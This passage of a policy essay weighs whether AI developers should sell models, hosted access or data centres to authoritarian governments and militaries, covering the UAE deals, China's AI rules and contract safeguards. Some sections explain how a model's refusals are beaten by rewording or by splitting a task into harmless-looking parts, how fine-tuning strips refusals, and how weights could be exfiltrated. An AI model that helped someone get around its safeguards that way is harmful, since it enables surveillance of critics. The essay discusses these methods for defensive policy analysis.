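Amodei admitted that the internet's record is discouraging, recalling that social media didn't weaken dictatorships as people had hoped around 2009. China controlled the internet by blocking foreign sites, making users register under their real names and holding Chinese platforms responsible for what people posted, although President Clinton had joked in 2000 that this would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. In 2019 the UAE blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype, while calls on ToTok, the app that Marczak tied to G42, worked.

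A government could block a hosted chatbot in the same way, or order a local partner to hand over the conversations. A model that runs on a phone would be much harder to control. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, expects dissidents to pass around small open models that give answers critical of their rulers. Amodei's hope therefore depends largely on open weights, which Anthropic doesn't offer for Claude. Even if dissidents had such models, the police would have larger ones and could punish people for having the wrong app. Police in Xinjiang have stopped people in the street to search their phones.

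Encrypted messaging can protect some people without bringing down their government, and AI might do the same. That is a good reason to let people in these countries have private accounts and to develop tools for them. It is not a reason to sign a contract with a ministry, because a ministry has no interest in protecting citizens from the government.

### Whether a refusal hands the market to China

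OpenAI makes this argument most directly. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said the world would have to choose between "democratic AI and autocratic [AI]", as quoted in Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*. OpenAI has a large financial stake in these sales because it needs customers abroad to pay for its investments, as Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) points out.

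Huawei is the best precedent for the argument. Many countries bought its mobile network equipment in the 2010s because it was good and cheap. When Britain decided in 2020 that Huawei was a security risk, it gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment from their 5G networks. If government offices build their software around Chinese models, those models might be just as hard to replace.

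But models are usually easier to replace than phone masts. A ministry that wants to move from Qwen to GPT can redirect its requests to another company's computers and test whether the answers are still good enough. This may take months if the ministry has adapted the model to its own work, but it doesn't require replacing physical equipment. American companies that lose a market today can therefore often win it back later with a better model.

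Beijing also gains less from a customer choosing an open-weight Chinese model than from an ordinary sale. If an Emirati ministry downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on its own machines, Alibaba may earn nothing and the Chinese government can't switch the model off. China gains more when Huawei or Alibaba also runs the data centre, because the customer then depends on a Chinese company every day. But a shortage of advanced chips limits how many large data centres Chinese companies can offer.

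A seller that uses this argument should show that the particular buyer would otherwise go to a Chinese supplier and that this would matter. That is plausible for a Gulf government choosing a national AI system, but much less so for OpenAI customers who want the very best model when no Chinese company has one to sell.

### Trade as a reason not to steal, race or fight

Patel's remark that trade leaves both countries better off suggests another benefit. A Chinese company that can buy access to GPT may have less reason to steal it, and a government whose economy depends on American AI has more to lose from a war.

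The evidence that selling reduces theft is weak. OpenAI sold to an Alibaba subsidiary and Anthropic refused to, yet both later suspected Alibaba or its affiliates of distillation. A developer that wants to build a rival model has reason to copy whether or not it can buy access, because no seller will let it use that access for distillation.

The historical evidence that trade prevents war is mixed. The British writer Norman Angell argued shortly before the First World War that trade and finance had made conquest pointless. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though Germany was one of Britain's largest trading partners. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade makes peace more likely only while both sides expect it to continue. Japan, for example, bought most of its oil from the US until the US stopped sales in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

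If Copeland is right, an unreliable supply may be worse than either a steady one or none. A customer that expects to lose access has reason to copy the model and build a substitute while it still can. Since the June 2026 directive, every foreign buyer has known that Washington can cut off a model in an evening, which weakens any claim that sales to China would build trust.

This argument has little to do with the Gulf monarchies, which face a larger danger from their own region. During the American war against Iran in 2026, companies building the AI campus in Abu Dhabi took measures to protect their workers and kept building, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report on Gulf data centres in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

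### OpenAI for Countries and Stargate UAE

OpenAI for Countries is the largest attempt to act on the case for selling. OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres in their countries, provide citizens with a customised ChatGPT, improve security, and set up a fund for local start-ups with money from both sides. In return, the partner country would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, most of them in the US. OpenAI aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase.

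The UAE was the first to sign up, in May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and credits President Trump with making the deal possible. The companies planned a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. The UAE also agreed to invest in American Stargate sites, on top of an earlier promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the US.

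Stargate UAE is part of a larger campus that the U.S. and UAE governments want to expand to five gigawatts. Under their agreement, a G42-led consortium with American partners is to build it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

Progress has been fairly quick, but nothing on the campus was known to be operating in early December 2026. On 8 December, Aarti Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings were complete. They will provide 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the owner, G42 company Khazna, was only starting to commission them, which means testing power, cooling and other systems before customers move in. The project will meet its 2026 target only if this testing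 goes very fast.

### What the Emirati government receives

The most famous part of the deal may also be the vaguest. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the Emirates would get ChatGPT Plus, a paid version, for the whole population. At the normal price of $20 a month, that would cost about $2.6 billion a year for roughly 11 million people. OpenAI itself promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which is a weaker commitment because people there could already use ChatGPT.

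The Emirati government has gained more than the public announcement suggested. In February 2026 Albergotti reported that OpenAI and G42 were adapting a version of ChatGPT for the government's use, fluent in the local dialect and possibly with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. People in the UAE would keep the global version, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits content.

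OpenAI published its rules for such versions the same day in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which prohibits helping with persecution or mass surveillance anywhere. For consumer products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that localisation will not change "the substance or balance of facts", though it may change the language or tone, and that the model will tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons.

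These promises are useful but have two gaps. First, the promise to tell users about omissions covers products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, which may not include a version that G42 helps to build for officials. Second, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, makes an exception for legal compliance in its limits on localisation. That exception is small in Estonia, where OpenAI is testing a version for students, but large in the UAE, where The Intercept reports that speech that damages "national unity" can bring life imprisonment or the death penalty.

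OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". A chatbot that taught officials to repeat the ruling family's views would be hard to reconcile with it, though nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed to build one. Outsiders could test for this by asking the government and global versions the same hundred questions about Emirati politics and comparing the answers.

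Four more agreements were announced on 2 November 2026. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's models help officials check applications against Abu Dhabi's rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The computing is done in data centres in the UAE. Another agreement lets the state investor Mubadala use AI to find and assess investments. OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, also agreed to spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools.

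Checking food permits is a nearly ideal use of a frontier model in an authoritarian country. It could save importers time, it leaves a record that a rejected applicant could dispute, and it gives the security services little they don't already have. The five-year agreement is harder to judge because "government" may include the police. If OpenAI's contract excludes the police, the company could answer much of the criticism by publishing that clause.

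Saudi Arabia has followed a similar course with a different American company. In November 2025 Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and Elon Musk's xAI announced plans for a data centre of at least 500 megawatts in the kingdom and for nationwide use of xAI's model, Grok. In February 2026 Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI. The newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that in September Humain was seeking another $2.5 billion from investors for its Saudi data centres and still planned to build more than six gigawatts of capacity. That would exceed the capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus, but most of it is still only planned.

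### Who gains leverage

Supporters of the Gulf agreements hope that a country that relies on American AI will listen to the US government. The UAE's dealings with China provide some evidence for this. G42 used to buy equipment from Huawei, but in late 2023, under American pressure, it said it would phase out Chinese hardware. A few months later Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, which CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* lists among several large deals between the two countries.

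Similar pressure had failed two years earlier. The United States wanted the UAE to limit its use of Huawei networks before it would sell the country F-35 fighters. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks and ordered 80 French Rafales. Unlike the F-35, Nvidia's chips had no good substitute that the UAE could buy elsewhere in 2023.

This comparison suggests that American leverage comes mostly from chips. Chinese models are months behind American ones and often free, so a threat to withdraw GPT would worry the Emirati government much less than a threat to stop shipping Nvidia servers. The comparison also suggests that the US can get what it wants on strategic alignment. Neither case involved domestic political reform, such as releasing a prisoner or allowing an opposition party, and the Emirati government has made no visible concession of that kind in return for AI.

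The customer can also gain leverage over the developer. The Baker Institute (2026) attributes the Gulf's rise as an AI centre mainly to its cheap energy and plentiful capital. If OpenAI came to depend on five gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi, it would hesitate to suspend an Emirati ministry's access. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, wants to make AI services an Emirati export. OpenAI advertises that Stargate UAE could serve everyone within 2,000 miles, up to half of the world's population. A bank in Mumbai might then rely on an American model, and Emirati officials could interrupt its access.

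Observers can look for signs of which side has the upper hand.

| Situation | Sign of supplier's leverage | Sign of customer's leverage |
|---|---|---|
| An office breaks the usage policy | The developer suspends it and the government accepts new limits | The developer ignores the breach to protect its other contracts |
| The government wants different answers | It settles for the standard model | The developer changes answers that no law requires it to change |
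| The two sides fall out | The government's services fail and it seeks terms | The government switches to another model within weeks |
| Washington considers tighter controls | The government changes its conduct to avoid them | The developer lobbies against the controls on its customer's behalf |

Few of these situations are publicly known to have occurred. No developer has announced that it suspended a Gulf ministry's access, which could mean that the ministries behave well, that nobody is checking or that developers handle such matters privately. The Huawei decision fits the last row and counts in Washington's favour. If OpenAI's version for the Emirati government follows the monarchy's line, that would count on the other side.

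The size of a deployment also affects the developer's leverage. OpenAI could leave the UAE at an expensive but manageable loss while 200 megawatts are still in testing, but leaving would be far harder once a large share of its customers' requests ran through Abu Dhabi. A developer that wants to keep its leverage should therefore be able to move that work elsewhere, and should occasionally do so to prove it can.

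### Gulf money in American developers

Accepting investment from a government is different from selling to it, and Anthropic's leaders were long more suspicious of Gulf investment than of Gulf customers. In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi money on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. In a July 2025 memo, Amodei explained why the company would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

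Amodei estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder for Anthropic without some of it. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich "dictators", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Anthropic had tried and failed to persuade Washington to block all companies from building large data centres in the Gulf, which left it at a disadvantage against rivals willing to build there. Amodei wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that would offset some of that disadvantage without giving the investors any control.

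Amodei rejected accusations of hypocrisy in advance, arguing that a company can consistently want a ban on something and still reluctantly do it once everyone else does. That is true in general, much as someone can campaign for higher taxes without donating to the government. But two months later Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies while OpenAI and Google continued. It was willing to act alone at a cost of a few hundred million dollars, but not when the cost might have been billions.

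MGX, the Emirati fund that Tahnoun chairs, invested in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. The Intercept accuses Anthropic of a double standard for warning about authoritarian AI while an authoritarian government owns part of the company. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Anthropic's arguments looked more like "a cynical policy position" than real hostility to authoritarian governments.

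Anthropic declined to comment and MGX did not reply. When the memo leaked in 2025, an Anthropic spokesman had told WIRED that the company wanted the supply chain for frontier models on American soil, and that it served the Middle East commercially under its usage policy. He was defending the distinction between selling access and building data centres, and did not address what an investor might gain.

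The charge of inconsistency is fair, because Anthropic's public papers describe a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments without mentioning the company's own shareholder. The charge of cynicism is weaker, because Anthropic gave up its Chinese customers and a purely cynical company would have kept them.

The Intercept also concedes that MGX's stake is probably small. The May investors put in a total of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so together they bought about 6.7% of Anthropic, and MGX bought only part of that. A shareholder of that size can't outvote the others. The money also gives MGX little leverage, because Anthropic already has it and can spend it whether or not MGX is pleased.

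Amodei wrote that the unspoken promise of future investment could give Gulf funds "some soft power", and he worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without making concessions. He proposed taking what it could get without concessions and to "hold firm if they ask".

Suppose a police force in Abu Dhabi pays a developer $20 million a year, and a fund under the same ruling family is considering investing $5 billion in the developer. If the developer found the police using its model to track critics, closing the account would cost it $20 million a year, and the fund might also withdraw, leaving the developer to raise the $5 billion elsewhere. The developer's executives could foresee this, so nobody in Abu Dhabi would need to make a threat.

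An investor can therefore have influence that a customer lacks, at least while the developer keeps needing large sums that few others can supply. Anthropic's planned stock market listing should reduce this problem by giving the company many more sources of capital. Until then, it could keep the staff who enforce its usage policy out of fundraising, and refuse to discuss funding and usage policy in the same negotiation.

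OpenAI is more exposed because it does several kinds of business with the same group of people. MGX is an investor in the American Stargate project and bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. G42 hosts OpenAI's data centre and helps sell its models. While Altman was signing the November 2026 agreements in Abu Dhabi, regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a new round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Jim Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An OpenAI employee who wanted to suspend an Emirati ministry's access would have to consider the company's relationships with MGX and G42 as well as with the ministry.

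Outsiders can't judge these conflicts without knowing how much the Gulf funds own. American securities rules require a company that goes public to name shareholders who own more than 5%. MGX's stake in Anthropic is probably smaller, so the public may learn its size only if Anthropic or MGX chooses to disclose it.

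## What form of access to sell, and on what conditions

A developer that agrees to serve a customer in an authoritarian country must still decide what to provide. Amodei would sell such countries cures but not data centres, and most real requests fall between the two. The table lists six forms of access, starting with the one that leaves the seller the most control.

| Form of access | What the seller can see | Can the seller withdraw it? | What the host could seize or copy | What the buyer gains |
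|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products made with AI, such as medicines | Orders | Future deliveries only | The product, but no model | The use of the product |
| Public app for citizens | Accounts and conversations | Yes, within minutes | Answers, and any conversations stored locally | A general assistant for the public |
| Hosted access with monitoring | Requests and answers, as far as the contract allows | Yes, within minutes | Answers, which it could use for distillation | A model that offices can build into their own software |
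| Dedicated system on a local cloud | The amount of use, plus whatever logs the contract provides for | Yes, while the seller controls the keys | Machines, stored data and possibly the weights | Data that stays in the country, and guaranteed capacity |
| Copy of the weights | Nothing | No, except future versions | It already has the model | A model it can retrain and nobody can switch off |
| Data centre | What its own models do there, but little about other tenants | It can remove its models but not the building | Chips, stored data and the weights of every model there | Computing power for any model |

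The last two rows could be in either order. A seller loses control of the model as soon as the buyer has a copy of the weights, whereas a developer that runs a data centre abroad, as OpenAI plans to at Stargate UAE, keeps control unless the host seizes the site. But a host that did so would have thousands of chips as well as the weights, and could use the chips to run or train other models.

The biggest step for the seller is from hosted access to a dedicated system, because that puts a working copy of the weights in the buyer's country. Some governments that ask for "sovereign AI" don't need this, because they only want their data to stay in the country. According to OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT*, the company can store a customer's conversations and files in a chosen region, and it treats where the model runs as a separate matter.

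Storing private conversations locally creates its own danger because the police can demand them, as they did with the data of Yahoo's Chinese users. Local storage adds much less danger for hospital records that the state already holds.

### Protecting weights in another country

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can transmit it in about 13 minutes.

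A developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by capping how much data leaves the data center each day. Because text takes up little space, a cap of 50 gigabytes would still allow about 12 billion tokens of answers a day, but sending out a terabyte of weights would take 20 days. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the developer should also encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys outside the country.

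The machines still have to decrypt the weights to use them. Some newer chips protect data while processing it and let a remote owner verify that nobody has altered the software. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail that defeats this protection on current server processors. The attacker needs physical access to connect a device costing less than $1,000 to the server's memory, and a host government can always get that access.

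These precautions work fairly well against a dishonest technician but badly against soldiers who take over the building. A better protection against seizure may be to send abroad only models whose theft would matter little. Since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier, a model released a year ago is probably no better than one a thief could download. The older model could do a ministry's routine work on computers in the buyer's country, while the developer handled harder questions on its own computers at home.

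### What a developer would have to accept in China

To serve the public in mainland China legally, an American developer would have to follow rules in force since August 2023, which are translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules would apply even if it ran the service from California, and the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply.

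The rules cover only services to the public, not a company's internal use of AI, as ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out. A carmaker's engineers in Shanghai could therefore use a model that the carmaker could not offer to its customers.

In China, a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before launch. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* says developers must file any model they built, fine-tuned or run themselves, while an app that uses someone else's filed model only needs to register. ChinaTalk puts the usual wait at two to five months. The regulator had accepted 988 filings by 30 June 2026, up from 796 at the end of February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* for the earlier figure. Chinese companies evidently get almost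 50 services a month through the process on average.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how to test the models. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 kinds of risky content. The first eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion and harming the national image. Others, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, are familiar from Western policies.

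| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to produce risky content | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics. Its questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model has to discuss them acceptably.

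The developer would have to train a Chinese version of its model rather than put a filter on its usual one, because the 90% requirement applies to the model's own output before any further processing. It would also need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly.

Companies may not always follow these guidelines in their rush to release new models, according to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. But the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree reported in its July 2026 newsletter that one official campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. The founder of a service called Alien Chat also faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

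The duties concerning users would be the hardest for an American developer to defend. Providers have to check what people type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content. If they discover someone using the service for illegal activities, they must keep the records and report it to the authorities. In 2009 a Chinese court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, to eleven years in prison for "inciting subversion of state power". A developer that followed these rules could be required to report a user like him.

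Officials can also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential, but a company that refuses Chinese customers for fear of distillation would be unlikely to want to rely on that duty.

Apple found a way to offer its AI service in China by using a Chinese partner's model. The regulator added Apple Intelligence to the approved list in July 2026, and Alibaba confirmed that its Qwen model would power the service in China (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* relays a Bloomberg report that Apple would keep its own models on the device while Alibaba censored the output. In October, Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, announced a test version with translation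 and writing tools but without the AI-powered Siri, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). This route suits Apple because it sells phones, but it would be of little use to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the partner's model would replace the product they sell.

### Whether a censored model is better than none

Most people ask chatbots about things like homework, recipes and medical symptoms, so Google's old defence of its censored Chinese search engine, that it could still answer most queries, has some force for chatbots too. If five of a user's thousand questions are political, a censored model can still help with the other 995.

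However, censorship is harder to notice in a chatbot than in a search engine, because a chatbot writes a fluent paragraph whether or not it has left something out. In July 2026, the non-profit Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Kimi K3 to assess Xi Jinping and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump, but it avoided both of these questions and suggested changing the subject. A user can at least recognise that evasion, whereas an answer that described the spring of 1989 but omitted the massacre would mislead more people.

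Models can restrict political criticism even when no government orders it. HRIC also describes a study of ten leading models, some from outside China, by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. HRIC suggests that models absorb the restrictions in the information they learn from. Developers' caution about local laws could have the same effect, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

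The best-documented national version of a Western model is the one OpenAI was developing with G42 for the Emirati government. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was adjusting its existing model through further training because training a new one would cost too much. The model may therefore still contain information about forbidden subjects, and officials might find prompts that elicit it.

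OpenAI promises notices in its consumer products that state what type of information an answer omits for legal reasons, and why. These notices are a valuable safeguard because a student in Dubai would learn that there is something to look up elsewhere. A government that wants to hide a subject's existence will dislike them, so its reaction is a good test of what it wants from the model.

A censored model is probably better than none if people lack a freer one, can see when it withholds something, and run no extra risk by asking it questions. A model sold under China's rules would not meet the last condition, and Chinese users already have good censored models. A censored model for the Gulf could meet the conditions if it shows clear notices when it withholds something and the police can't get users' conversations.

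### Conditions in the contract

A ministry's promises offer little protection if only its own country's courts can enforce them. The contract can require arbitration in London, but arbitrators can only award money, which doesn't help someone the police have already arrested. A developer should therefore rely mainly on conditions it can enforce itself from abroad.

The contract should name the permitted tasks and the offices that may carry them out. A list of prohibited uses is not enough, because a ministry can describe almost anything as "public safety". *Introducing OpenAI for Chile* describes a November 2026 agreement between OpenAI and the Chilean government, led by its science ministry. The stated purposes are responsible use of AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. Chile's courts and newspapers can object if "public administration" comes to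 include spying on critics. In an authoritarian country, the contract needs to be much more specific. The ruler can still override it, but a narrow list shows the developer what normal use looks like, which makes abuse easier to spot.

Audits are easy for a government to defeat. It can deny the auditors visas, show them an office prepared for the visit, or pressure local accountants. The developer can make a refused audit grounds for suspending access, so that the government gains nothing by stalling.

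Logs are more reliable if the developer keeps its own copy outside the customer's country, but customers with sensitive data will want to keep the logs themselves. American agencies can run ChatGPT Gov in their own cloud accounts, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* says the company's usage policies still apply there. A developer without logs, however, has to trust the customer to follow its policies. One compromise is for the developer to record which account made each request, when, and for what type of task, and leave names and documents with the customer.

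The right to suspend service holds up best, provided that the developer controls the switch from abroad. For a dedicated system, the developer can set the machines to stop unless they receive a new key every day. But the government may still be able to pressure the developer by threatening its local employees. In September 2021 Apple and Google, which controlled their app stores from California, removed an app that allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny hoped to use to coordinate votes against Russia's ruling party. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees, according to the *New York Times*.

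A developer can reduce this risk by having no employees in the country, or only salespeople without access to the system. It should also take payment in advance, so that the customer can't punish a suspension by withholding money.

Suspension is also a weak threat if it would hurt people who weren't responsible for the misuse. No developer wants to switch off sixty hospitals because a ministry misused one account, and the ministry knows that. If the developer can suspend access separately for each office and task, it can stop the abuse without disrupting everything else. The threat is also more believable if the customer can return to its old system within days, although this gives the developer less commercial power over the customer.

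### Refusals built into the model

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. These refusals apply at all hours, including on dedicated systems and in offices that no auditor has visited, and local officials can't intimidate a model as they can an employee.

In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic mostly teaches its models principles, along with a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on biological weapons. The company had found that a model trained on a list of rules doesn't apply them well to new cases. He said the models should normally do what people ask but refuse to harm others. OpenAI also prohibits, in every country, using its models for manipulation or to erode "participation in civic processes".

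A model can refuse a harmful request only if it can detect the harm. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 divided their attack into harmless-looking tasks, and an official could do the same. He could ask for a summary of one person's posts, then for a list of that person's friends, and combine the results into a profile himself.

A user whose request is refused can reword it and try again. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to profile a critic, and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of success. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with 45 attempts it rises to 90%. Refusals are much more useful when access is hosted and monitored, because a series of refusals from one account is a warning that the developer can act on.

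A buyer who holds the weights can train away a model's refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful test requests. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a government can spend far more. The same kind of training can also make a model refuse requests the government dislikes, such as any question about the ruler's health.

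### A health ministry's request

Suppose the health ministry of an authoritarian state asks a developer for a model to manage the records of its 60 public hospitals. The ministry wants the weights on its own servers because the country's law forbids sending patient data abroad. The model would summarise doctors' notes, check prescriptions, assign billing codes and carry out "population risk analysis".

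If the hospitals discharge 3,000 patients a day and the model saves a doctor 15 minutes on each discharge summary, it frees 750 hours a day for treating patients. An open-weight model could save most of that time, but the ministry would like a model that makes fewer mistakes.

The last item poses most of the danger. In 2022, Iranian security forces searched hospitals for wounded protesters. Doctors can sometimes protect such patients by describing their injuries vaguely, so that a search by diagnosis code misses them. A model that reads every note could still identify who had been hit by shotgun pellets. It could also identify people with HIV or a psychiatric history.

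The developer should therefore negotiate over each part of the request separately.

| The ministry asks for | The developer offers |
|---|---|
| Weights on the ministry's servers | A dedicated system on a local cloud that the ministry doesn't run, with a year-old model and keys held abroad |
| Access to all records | One patient at a time, for staff on the ward treating that patient |
| Any public health purpose | Summaries, prescription checks and billing codes, with written agreement for anything new |
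| Logs kept by the ministry | A second copy abroad, without names or medical details |
| Five years of uninterrupted service | A separate switch for each hospital and task, and a tested way back to the old system |

A daily limit would help enforce the second of these terms. If the system accepted 4,000 records a day, searching the files of eight million patients would take about five and a half years. But searching the files of the 2,000 people treated in the capital's hospitals during the week of a protest would use only half a day's allowance. The developer should also compare requests with admissions, and look into a ward that suddenly asks about hundreds of patients who went home last month. The ministry could falsify the admissions data, so some risk would remain.

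That risk is acceptable for the first three tasks, because refusing to serve the hospitals wouldn't prevent the search. The ministry could run it with a downloaded model. If the developer found evidence of such a search on its own system, it would have to block the account involved.

The ministry does need to look across patients to detect a measles outbreak, but it doesn't need names at that stage. The system could give it the number of cases in each district and hide any group smaller than ten. Local doctors, who already know their patients, could follow up individual cases. If the ministry insisted on a searchable list of names instead, the developer should decline the contract.

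## How military requests differ from commercial ones

The hospital contract was acceptable because the developer could watch how each office used the model and switch off one office without the others. An army would probably refuse both conditions, and it may be right to, because a unit at war can't let a foreign technician read its requests or suspend its software during a battle. The developer then has less information to go on, and if the army belongs to the developer's own country, refusing the request can do the developer far more harm than losing the contract.

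### What changes when the customer is a military

Mistakes do more damage in military work than in commercial work. An accountant can correct 10 misread invoices out of 1,000 next month, but if a model wrongly labels 10 of 1,000 buildings as missile depots, people may die before anyone notices. Refusing military requests can also lead to deaths, because soldiers with worse intelligence are more likely to be killed or to hit the wrong target.

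The developer may also be unable to see how the customer uses the model. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. The system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The Pentagon is therefore in nearly the same position as a customer with its own copy of the weights.

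Commercial customers usually accept the developer's usage policy or buy elsewhere. Armed forces accept technical limits from suppliers, such as a helicopter's maximum safe altitude, but they object to a supplier deciding whom they may watch or attack. In a democracy, elected politicians and the law decide that.

A commercial customer that dislikes a developer's terms can do little except buy from someone else. The developer's own government can cancel its contracts with every agency, exclude it from other companies' military work, or threaten to compel it to supply the model. A foreign army has much less power over an American company.

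US export law is stricter for foreign militaries than for commercial buyers, but how much stricter depends on the country. Section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations requires a licence to send certain products to military users in China, Russia and a few other countries. It covers every product under the regulations for Russia but only a list of products for China, and model weights don't appear to be on that list. To block a sale of weights to the Chinese military, the government would have to rely on the Entity List or on the separate rule about military intelligence, which covers any product and also restricts the help that Americans may give.

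Neither military rule names the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but the State Department's arms export rules treat help with operating a weapon as a "defense service". Engineers who adapted a model to guide Saudi missiles would probably need the department's approval, while a developer whose model translated a Saudi general's letters would not. In July 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring licences for exports to certain foreign police and security agencies, but the Biden administration left office without adopting the proposal.

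### Four customers

The table gives a real example of each combination of customer and government.

| Customer | Example | What the democratic-lead argument implies | How the customer could abuse its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian office in a democracy | Chile's science ministry, with OpenAI | Sell | Spying on critics, though courts and newspapers could expose it |
| Military in a democracy | The Pentagon, with Anthropic and then OpenAI | Sell | Watching its own citizens or killing civilians abroad |
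| Civilian office in an autocracy | Abu Dhabi officials who check food imports, with OpenAI | Probably sell, but refuse a ministry in Beijing | Lending its access to the security services |
| Military in an autocracy | The Chinese army, with DeepSeek | Refuse | Attacking a neighbour or crushing protests |

The democratic-lead argument depends on which side the customer is on. Under this argument, an American developer should help the US Army and turn away even a harmless-looking ministry in Beijing. But the argument gives no reason to stop the US Army from using a model to watch Americans, because that wouldn't help China catch up.

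Worries about abuse of power apply to both the American and Chinese governments. In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain in US Army intelligence, revealed that the Army had about 1,500 plainclothes agents watching protests and other lawful political activity at home. Newspapers investigated, the Senate held hearings and the Army cut the programme back. When the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, no court or newspaper in China could hold it to account.

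That difference justifies more trust in a democracy's army, but not unlimited trust. The American programme ran for years before Pyle spoke out, and he knew about it because it needed so many people. If a model did the work of most of those 1,500 agents, fewer people could reveal it.

Requests from the army of an authoritarian ally are harder to judge. In January 2024, UN experts said there were credible accusations that the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group accused of mass killings in Sudan. The UAE denies this. An American developer that sold the Emirati army a model would have little chance of learning whether officers used it to organise arms supplies to the group. Developers could reasonably refuse such armies intelligence and combat uses by default, and consider narrow tasks such as translating maintenance manuals.

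### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic relaxed its usual policy to let the Pentagon use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

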